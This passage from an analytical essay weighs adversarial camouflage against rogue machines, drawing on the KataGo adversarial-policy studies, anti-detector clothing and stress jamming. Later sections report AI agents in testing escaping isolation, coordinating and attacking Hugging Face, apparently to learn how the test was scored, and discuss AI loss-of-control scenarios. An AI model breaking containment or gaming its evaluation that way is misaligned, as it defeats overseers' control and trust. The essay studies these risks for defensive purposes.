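Clothing that changes its appearance could make such late or random choices practical. Seck reports on US Army trials in the Arctic that aim for ordinary camouflage that adapts faster to a changing landscape. NextGen Defense, a trade publication, describes a flexible material modelled on squid skin and built from tiny reflectors and thin metal films. Its appearance in visible and infrared light changes when someone stretches or bends it, or when its surroundings change. In principle, this could cut the time needed to change disguise from weeks to seconds. But the wearer would still have to know which appearance works, and changing it during an encounter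 gives the detector another chance to find them.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Perhaps only immature software has these weaknesses, and any machine capable enough to be dangerous will not have them. The board game Go allows a fairly clean test of this, because its best programs have played at a superhuman level for years.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker trained by repeatedly playing a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

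The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead. When Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it found a more serious weakness.

The attacking program lures KataGo, a Go program, into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo searches through possible continuations to choose its moves, and more search normally makes it stronger. At 4,096 steps of search per move, it plays far better than the best humans, but an unprotected version lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of each lost game, its estimated chance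 of winning was typically above 99%, often until one move before the capture. The attacker learned to exploit KataGo without becoming good at Go, and it loses to human amateurs.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals practised with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before, so for about three years the developers had no such failures to learn from.

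KataGo's developers responded quickly once they knew about the ring attack. From mid-December 2022, they started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. A version released in May 2023 won all 50 games against the old attacker, even with little search. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against repaired versions, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against the May release, which now had 4,096 steps of search.

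Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more ambitious repairs. They tested the May 2024 version of KataGo, which the project had kept training on ring positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other, and they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer in case the old design was to blame. All three defended programs were vulnerable to newly trained ring attackers. With 65,536 steps of search, the updated KataGo lost 56% of games, the defender from the nine rounds lost 42%, and the transformer lost 78%.

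Of these experiments, the nine rounds most closely resemble the cycle of disguise and retraining. Given a modest amount of search, each repaired program usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, so old attacks were of little use. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender against them, but the final attacker needed only 26% of the computing that had gone into training the program it faced. Defending against a known attack was easy, but the defence failed against a fresh search, which puts a household at a disadvantage if it owns one published design and can't run its own search.

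In a discussion of the research under *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer David Wu explained why the repairs generalised so poorly. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and rings rarely occur in those games. The number of possible ring fights is enormous, because rings vary in size, in whether the stones inside them are safe, and in other ways. Each attacker settles on one or two that KataGo handles badly, so a repair fixes those and leaves the rest. Kneeling workers are similarly rare in detectors' training images.

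Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to remove such weaknesses. The attacker can only place a stone or pass, the program is far better than humans on average, and better play doesn't have to make it less resistant to attack. A street camera has to deal with any object in any light. If developers can't remove the weaknesses from Go programs, they will probably struggle to remove them from street cameras.

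This argument is persuasive that weaknesses exist, but much less persuasive that people in hiding could find them. The Go attackers could play as many games as they needed against an opponent that did not change, and losing did them no harm. A more capable defender was also harder to beat. One later attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds when that program used 512 steps of search, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical.

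More encouragingly for a fallback, people can learn these attacks. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. Discovering the trick took a laboratory, but one person could then teach it to another. A disguise as simple as a cardboard box could spread the same way, but so could the news that machines had learned to recognise it.

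A more recent human victory offers little evidence about these blind spots, because it came from sound play with a head start rather than a trick. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin lost the first game heavily, then chose an opening that shrank the open part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The match still shows the value of being able to change a plan between encounters.

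### Make-up from 2010 and a shirt from 2026

Camouflage against cameras has followed much the same pattern as the Go results, with particular weaknesses disappearing and new ones turning up. In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey designed CV Dazzle, a series of make-up styles and haircuts meant to stop software from finding a face. It targeted the Viola–Jones detector, which dates from 2001 and was then in common use.

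That detector compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. One typical comparison is

$$f=\bar b_{\text{cheeks}}-\bar b_{\text{eyes}}$$

where $\bar b$ is the average brightness of a region. The eyes are usually darker than the cheeks, so $f$ is positive for most faces. The software makes many such comparisons in stages and rejects a patch of the image as soon as it fails one stage. In an invented example, a stage requires $f$ to be at least 0.1. A bare face with cheeks at 0.70 and eyes at 0.40 scores 0.30 and passes. Make-up that darkens the cheeks to 0.45 lowers the score to 0.05, and the software never gets to the later stages. An artist who understood these rules could design against them by hand, which is hardly possible with a modern neural network.

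CV Dazzle did not work against the neural networks that later replaced this kind of detector, because they rely on many more cues. Developers switched mainly because the networks were more accurate, and would have done so even if nobody had worn the make-up. A routine upgrade can therefore defeat a disguise that no machine has detected. In the worked example, such an upgrade would end the protection early, however long the noticing step took.

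The artist Simon Weckert expects this to happen to his digital camouflage shirt, which he made after police put up object-recognition cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a subway stop in Berlin. Koebler describes how Weckert adjusted a random pattern step by step until YOLO stopped detecting a person. At the demonstration, the box around Koebler disappeared whenever he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. This was not a controlled test, as it included no count of misses and no ordinary flowery shirt for comparison.

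Weckert compares the project to seasonal fashion: "Every time there's a new YOLO, a new pattern will come out." This plan is realistic because anybody can download a new YOLO version and design a pattern against it, which lets the designer respond to each release. But the police haven't said which model their cameras use, so Weckert can't promise that the shirt works on them. A shirt made for last year's YOLO protects its owner only from cameras that haven't been updated, and the owner can't tell which those are. Koebler adds that many earlier designs by other artists no longer work.

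### What AI contributes to each side

Most steps of the cycle are skilled computer work, which AI models increasingly do by themselves. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they complete half of the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 455*, this length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 2026. METR also reports that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and have become harder to measure.

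Retraining an existing detector on labelled images of a new disguise might well fit into twelve hours, which is more than a full working day. These models do this kind of job best, because they can check the result against test images and try again if it is poor. A machine with aims of its own, an advanced model and enough computing power could perhaps retrain its detector without human engineers, but a faulty car couldn't.

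Inventing a new kind of defence is harder. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents make progress on research tasks where success is easy to check, but not yet on open-ended ones. In two case studies, agents spent six days on the central question of an unpublished paper and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the agents' output.

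These limits are only a little reassuring for someone in hiding. The methods for retraining a detector are already public, so a machine can learn to recognise a striped shirt without original research.

AI can also shorten the step that mattered most in the worked example, which was noticing that the detector had missed people. A vision-language model could search stored footage for them, which is tedious work for a human reviewer. The model might have blind spots too, but a disguise would have to fool both it and the detector to go unnoticed. If this cut the noticing time from 60 days to one, the share of protected time in the example would fall from 61% to 36%.

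On the other side, programs already do much of the searching. The noRecognition project ran 31 million tests, and Weckert's repeated adjustments are a small version of the same process. Automated attackers can also recover quickly after a weakness is fixed. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker that targeted error-correction software for quantum computers, which is very different from camera software. Its success rate fell from 91.2% to 16.2% after the software was trained on such attacks, but a newly trained attacker then found a different weakness.

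All of these attackers could repeatedly try something and measure the result. An AI assistant could do the same for a family overnight if it had a copy of the machine's detector. If the family has only seen the machine from a window, the assistant can test only against public models that seem likely to be similar, and the first test against the machine itself comes when somebody goes outside.

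## Whether camouflage could protect people from rogue machines

If a family first tests a disguise by going outside, the disguise may fail. It may also hide them from machines that aren't rogue, many of which are safe to be near only because they detect people and stop.

### Machines that stop for people

Suppose a delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Its software takes half a second to react, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. To stop, it needs

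$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}=10\times0.5+\frac{10^2}{2\times5}=15\ \text{metres}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the reaction time and $a$ the deceleration. Now someone steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead. If the vehicle detects them at once, it stops with 5 metres to spare. If a patterned coat delays detection by one second, only 10 metres are left. The vehicle uses up 5 of them before it starts to brake and hits the person at about 25 km/h.

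The same delay barely affects a weapon that searches for people, because it can detect the person a second later. Camouflage that is too weak to protect anyone from a weapon can therefore cause a road accident. Printed patterns often lose much of their effect well within 20 metres, which makes such an accident less likely, but the reflective strips that IIHS tested kept two cars from braking at all.

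The other outfits in those night-time tests also had erratic effects. The table shows how much the two cars slowed on average, in per cent, with low-beam headlights.

| Dummy's clothes | Honda, unlit road | Honda, dim crosswalk | Honda, bright crosswalk | Mazda, unlit road | Mazda, dim crosswalk | Mazda, bright crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 9 | 39 | 30 | 31 | 84 |
| White | 0 | 95 | 62 | 38 | 33 | 32 |
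| Reflective jacket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 58 | 62 |
| Reflective strips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A white sweatshirt made the Honda nearly stop in dim light but had no effect on an unlit road. The reflective jacket helped with the Mazda in most conditions but never with the Honda. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of all runs and the Mazda in 88%, so pedestrians can't rely on clothing to make cars detect them either.

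Earlier research by IIHS found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces crashes with them by 27% overall, but makes almost no difference on dark roads. If camouflage cancelled the whole benefit, the wearer's crash rate would rise by about 37% (1/0.73 ≈ 1.37). This rough estimate is for cars with a human driver who can still see the wearer and brake, a backup that driverless delivery vehicles lack.

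Some robots depend on detection in the same way. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. If it failed to detect the person, it would presumably keep working.

Hiding is also the wrong response to most recorded malfunctions, because the machines failed to avoid something. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the US road-safety regulator identified 16 crashes of Avride's self-driving vehicles, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Some changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, and some hit stationary objects. Avride later recalled 223 vehicles to update their software.

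Such updates don't always work. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* covers Waymo robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing. NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing its fix. People therefore have reason to want a fallback against faulty vehicles, but a child getting off a school bus needs the robotaxi to detect them.

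Camouflage may well meet three of the four requirements for a fallback against a malfunctioning vehicle. It might work on the vehicle's detector, it only has to work for a second, and a household could have it ready. But it fails the fourth requirement, that it must not leave people worse off, because each of these properties makes it more dangerous to wear. It does not fail this requirement against a machine like the guard robot that mistakes residents for intruders.

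### Robots that become cautious

A machine could also stop because it has noticed the camouflage. Anderson and Shumailov, in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that it is far easier to detect an attack on a model than to build a model that resists every attack. They propose that a robot should switch to a more careful mode when it detects signs of an attack. A car, for example, might sound an alarm and stop safely.

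The Taboo Trap is a method for detecting attacks. Engineers choose certain internal values or outputs of a neural network and train it never to produce them on ordinary images. If the network later produces enough of them, it has probably received an image unlike its training images, and the machine raises an alarm. In principle, this method could react to a cardboard box as well as to a computed pattern.

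For someone in the path of a faulty car, an alarm of this kind would be better than invisibility, because the car would stop. But the wearer can't choose the response. The philosopher David Danks warns in IEEE Spectrum that a system's response to an adversarial attack is hard to predict. Whoever controls a weapon could instead program it to search more closely wherever the alarm goes off.

The Taboo Trap also makes it harder to hide from an unknown model. Engineers can choose different forbidden values each time they train the network. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Robots, manners and stress* explains that an attacker then can't find a trick for one model of car and use it against every other. If a manufacturer spread ten such versions evenly across its machines, a pattern that beat only one version would work on a tenth of them, and the wearer couldn't tell which ones.

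Someone could exploit the robots' caution by filling an area with adversarial patterns so that every robot there stays in its careful mode, which Anderson and Shumailov call stress jamming. Residents under threat might want this if the machines outside still had their safety software. But the patterns would also stop any driverless ambulance, and Anderson and Shumailov note that cars halting for adversarial images could cause chaos in city traffic. They did not test stress jamming and left it for future research.

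### Weapons that look for people

Camouflage has most to offer against weapons, because being detected is what puts someone in danger from them. The weapon need not be military. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a research test in which a hacked humanoid robot stabbed a mock human hand. A patterned shirt would do little against a robot already within arm's reach, especially if the hacker was watching through its camera. It might help earlier, while the robot was still searching a house for the person wearing it.

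Patterned clothes can defeat some detectors they weren't designed for, but they may do little against detectors hardened to resist such patterns. A person facing a rogue machine usually can't tell which kind of detector it uses or what other sensors it has.

The walking outfit of shirt, trousers and hat sometimes escaped detection for three seconds, but it would almost never have done so for twenty. If that held against a real weapon, the outfit would be of some use against a drone that passes overhead once, but almost none against one that circles, which would have longer to detect the wearer. A person could also run about nine metres in three seconds, perhaps far enough to reach a doorway.

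The best argument for deception as civilian self-defence is that unarmed people under attack can still make themselves harder to find, and even a short delay may give them time to reach shelter. The city that BLDGBLOG imagines works on the same principle, where a maze of mirrors would delay a robot without defeating it.

The argument works only if people would have been in the open anyway. Suppose someone faces a 1% risk of harm each day indoors and a 10% risk outdoors, and a disguise halves the outdoor risk (all three numbers are invented). The disguise cuts their risk from 10% to 5% if they have to fetch water, but their risk rises from 1% to 5% if they leave a cellar because they trust the disguise. The Russian soldiers who crossed open ground in thermal ponchos seem to have made this mistake.

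### Not knowing which kind of machine it is

People may have to decide whether to hide before they know whether a machine will brake for them or attack them. Let $p$ be the chance that it seeks people, $a$ the chance that such a machine harms someone it detects, and $b$ the chance that a braking machine harms someone it misses. If camouflage turns a detection into a miss in a share $h$ of encounters with either kind, it changes the wearer's risk per encounter by

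$$\Delta=h\,\big[(1-p)\,b-p\,a\big]$$

Camouflage is worth wearing only if $\Delta$ is negative, which requires $p$ to be greater than $b/(a+b)$. If $a=0.5$ and $b=0.01$ (again invented numbers, with $b$ small because most people near a vehicle are not in its path), camouflage is worth wearing once more than about one machine in 50 is hunting people. The proportion is practically zero on an ordinary street, but it could easily be above that threshold in a town under drone attack.

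The effectiveness of the camouflage, $h$, does not affect whether $\Delta$ is positive or negative. A more effective pattern increases both the benefit in the right situation and the harm in the wrong one, so someone who has misjudged the machine is better off with a less effective pattern. In practice, $h$ would differ between the two kinds of machine, which would shift the threshold somewhat.

Officials would face the same uncertainty on a larger scale, though with far more information than a person in the street, who has only a few seconds to act. In RAND's exercise on runaway AI agents, the players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and they stressed the need to identify the attacker quickly.

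### An AI with aims of its own

The clearest recent case of AI systems attacking a target nobody had given them took place entirely on computer networks. In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

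Clothing would have made no difference because the agents weren't looking for anyone. An AI trying to find people could use phone locations, payment records or door locks without analysing camera images. Camouflage could matter only if such a system controlled machines that search for people by sight.

The agents' methods are still relevant to that case because the agents divided up the work and shared what they learned. METR found that some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. If similar software directed a fleet of robots, it could send one to investigate a suspicious shape and pass the result to the rest. If the software could also be retrained quickly, a disguise might last for days rather than months.

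People would have one temporary advantage, because an AI that had just taken over a city's robots would start with the detectors already installed in them, including their blind spots. A disguise known to work on those robots might get people through the first hours. But an AI able to take over the robots could probably also lower the detectors' confidence threshold without retraining them.

### Stopping the system instead of hiding from it

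Vermeer's assessment for RAND is about a far more extreme emergency, in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. It considers three responses the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce strong fields over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 of them. Buildings would weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal walls would cut its strength to a tenth. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike. The pulse could also destroy the power and communications that people need to fight back, while an AI with shielded robots kept operating.

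Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would fail within about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet.

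The remaining option is to release other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves and use up the computing power it needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would search for and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two options but highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI with enough freedom to succeed might also escape control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that prevention and planning matter more. If the authorities can identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably work better. Somani, Friedman and colleagues write in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that containment may also fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anybody notices. They found no clear threshold at which an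 incident should trigger an emergency response.

Camouflage is no substitute for any of this, because it leaves the machine running. At most it protects people until the machine is stopped, and several simpler measures also do that.

### Walls, distance and power cuts

The woman in the doorway could have shut the door. A closed door does better than a shirt on all four tests. It blocks ordinary cameras, thermal cameras and lidar, whatever software the machine runs and however it is retrained. If the machine already knows that she is inside, the door still slows it down, whereas a shirt that has failed does nothing. The door is not complete protection, because radar can penetrate some walls and doors, sound can pass through them, and a weapon may be able to destroy them.

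Some interiors can confuse robots as well as block them. The roboticist John Rogers, quoted by BLDGBLOG, found that laser-guided robots could hardly navigate corridors lined with light-absorbing rubber, and that mirrors made them act as if there were more rooms to explore. These findings were accidental and date from before 2017. The robots relied heavily on one kind of sensor, and newer robots may cope better.

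Distance helps against every kind of rogue machine. Near the Berkeley campus, Shumailov once met a food-delivery robot that sped up when he tried to pass and kept bumping into him until he stepped off the pavement. Distance gives a pedestrian time to get out of a vehicle's path, and a person farther from an armed drone covers fewer pixels in its camera image. But few people can outrun a drone, and moving away across open ground may attract attention.

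Cutting power stops a machine that is plugged in or whose controlling software runs in a data centre. A robot with a charged battery and its own detector would carry on. Cutting communications stops a remote operator but not a weapon that chooses its own targets. People nearby may also lose phone service and emergency warnings.

Covering a machine's sensors can be more effective than disguising a person. Anderson and Shumailov mention people who covered security robots with tarpaulins, smeared sauce on their sensors or tipped delivery robots over. Covering a camera works against any detection model because the camera records nothing useful. However, all these methods require someone to walk up to the machine, which is reasonable with a slow delivery robot but too dangerous with an armed one.

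No published study seems to have compared camouflage with these alternatives against the same machine. On the available evidence, a patterned shirt makes the most sense for someone who has to cross open ground between two walled shelters.

### Publishing a disguise or keeping it secret

Whoever finds a disguise that works has to decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets everyone prepare, but it also lets the machines' developers add the disguise to their training images. A secret disguise may keep working for longer, but it protects hardly anyone.

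A simple model shows how badly secrecy scales. Suppose each person who knows about the disguise has a chance $q$ of leaking it before an emergency, independently of the others, and a leak makes it useless. If $n$ people know, the expected number who still have a working disguise when they need it is

$$E=n(1-q)^n$$

With $q=1\%$, telling 10 people protects 9 on average, and telling 100 protects about 37. Telling 1,000 protects almost nobody, because the secret is nearly certain to get out. The best number to tell is about $1/q$, here 100, which is enough for a military unit or a few streets but not for a town.

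A secret disguise is also hard to test. If ten people each try it once and all stay hidden, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because a disguise with that failure rate would pass the test about one time in 20. Better evidence requires more trials on more machines, and every trial increases the chance that the design will leak. The strongest noRecognition patterns are still private, so they have this problem.

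A trusted organisation might test patterns in private and release them only in an emergency. It would then have to distribute the patterns when the internet might be down and printers might have no power. The machines' developers would receive them at about the same time as the public.

Some advice still works after it is published. A government could teach people to take cover, for example, because developers can't easily train a camera to find someone who stays behind a wall. The more a method depends on a particular flaw in a detector, the more it needs secrecy, which makes it a poor way to protect a whole population.

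### What the law allows

The law of war has long permitted ruses, including camouflage and decoys. It forbids perfidy, which means gaining an enemy's trust by pretending to have legal protection and then betraying that trust, for example by attacking while falsely displaying the Red Cross emblem.

Adversarial patterns can make it unclear whether a deception is perfidy. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), the legal researcher Jonathan Kwik imagines soldiers wearing patterned sunglasses that make an autonomous tank classify them as Red Cross staff. The soldiers have misled a machine rather than a person, and they may not know why the tank spares them. Kwik leaves open whether this is perfidy. The case of civilians who only want to stay hidden is much simpler, because they are not using the deception to attack anyone.

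A disguise might also send a weapon towards somebody else, such as a neighbour. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* suggests that deflecting a weapon without directing it at a new target may be difficult to describe as an attack. Someone who hides has therefore probably not launched an attack in the legal sense, and responsibility for the violence would stay with the side that fired.

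In peacetime, the legal question is whether tricking a machine counts as hacking it. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) applied the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, to several invented cases and found the answer unclear. Lawmakers wrote the act with break-ins in mind, but its wording is broad and courts have interpreted it broadly. No court appears to have settled the question since the paper was published.

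They point out that a good rule is hard to write because it would have to punish someone who tricks a driverless car into misreading its surroundings but tolerate someone who uses similar techniques, such as make-up, to avoid face recognition. Researchers also don't always know whether testing a system might break the law, which is another obstacle to finding out whether a disguise works before anybody needs it.

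### Misuse

A pattern that hides a family from a hijacked robot would also hide a burglar from a security camera, and it could help an attacker get past the sensors that guard a hospital or a power station. Publishing a reliable disguise makes it available to all of them, and burglars and attackers would have many more chances to use it than a family waiting for an emergency that may never come. Guards and neighbours could still see the burglar, so the harm is greatest where software has replaced human watchers.

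Someone could also give people adversarial patterns to get them killed. Researchers at MIT 3D-printed an ordinary-looking turtle that Google's image classifier consistently labelled as a rifle. In a fictional scenario by Kwik, an army gives such turtles to civilians at a market, and the enemy's automatic sentry guns shoot dozens of the people carrying them. Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles would itself be an unlawful attack on civilians.

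The same trick would work with free "protective" shirts in an emergency. People can't tell by looking at a pattern whether it makes a detector miss the wearer or classify the wearer as an armed soldier. Somebody would have to test the shirt on the machine's own detector to find out.
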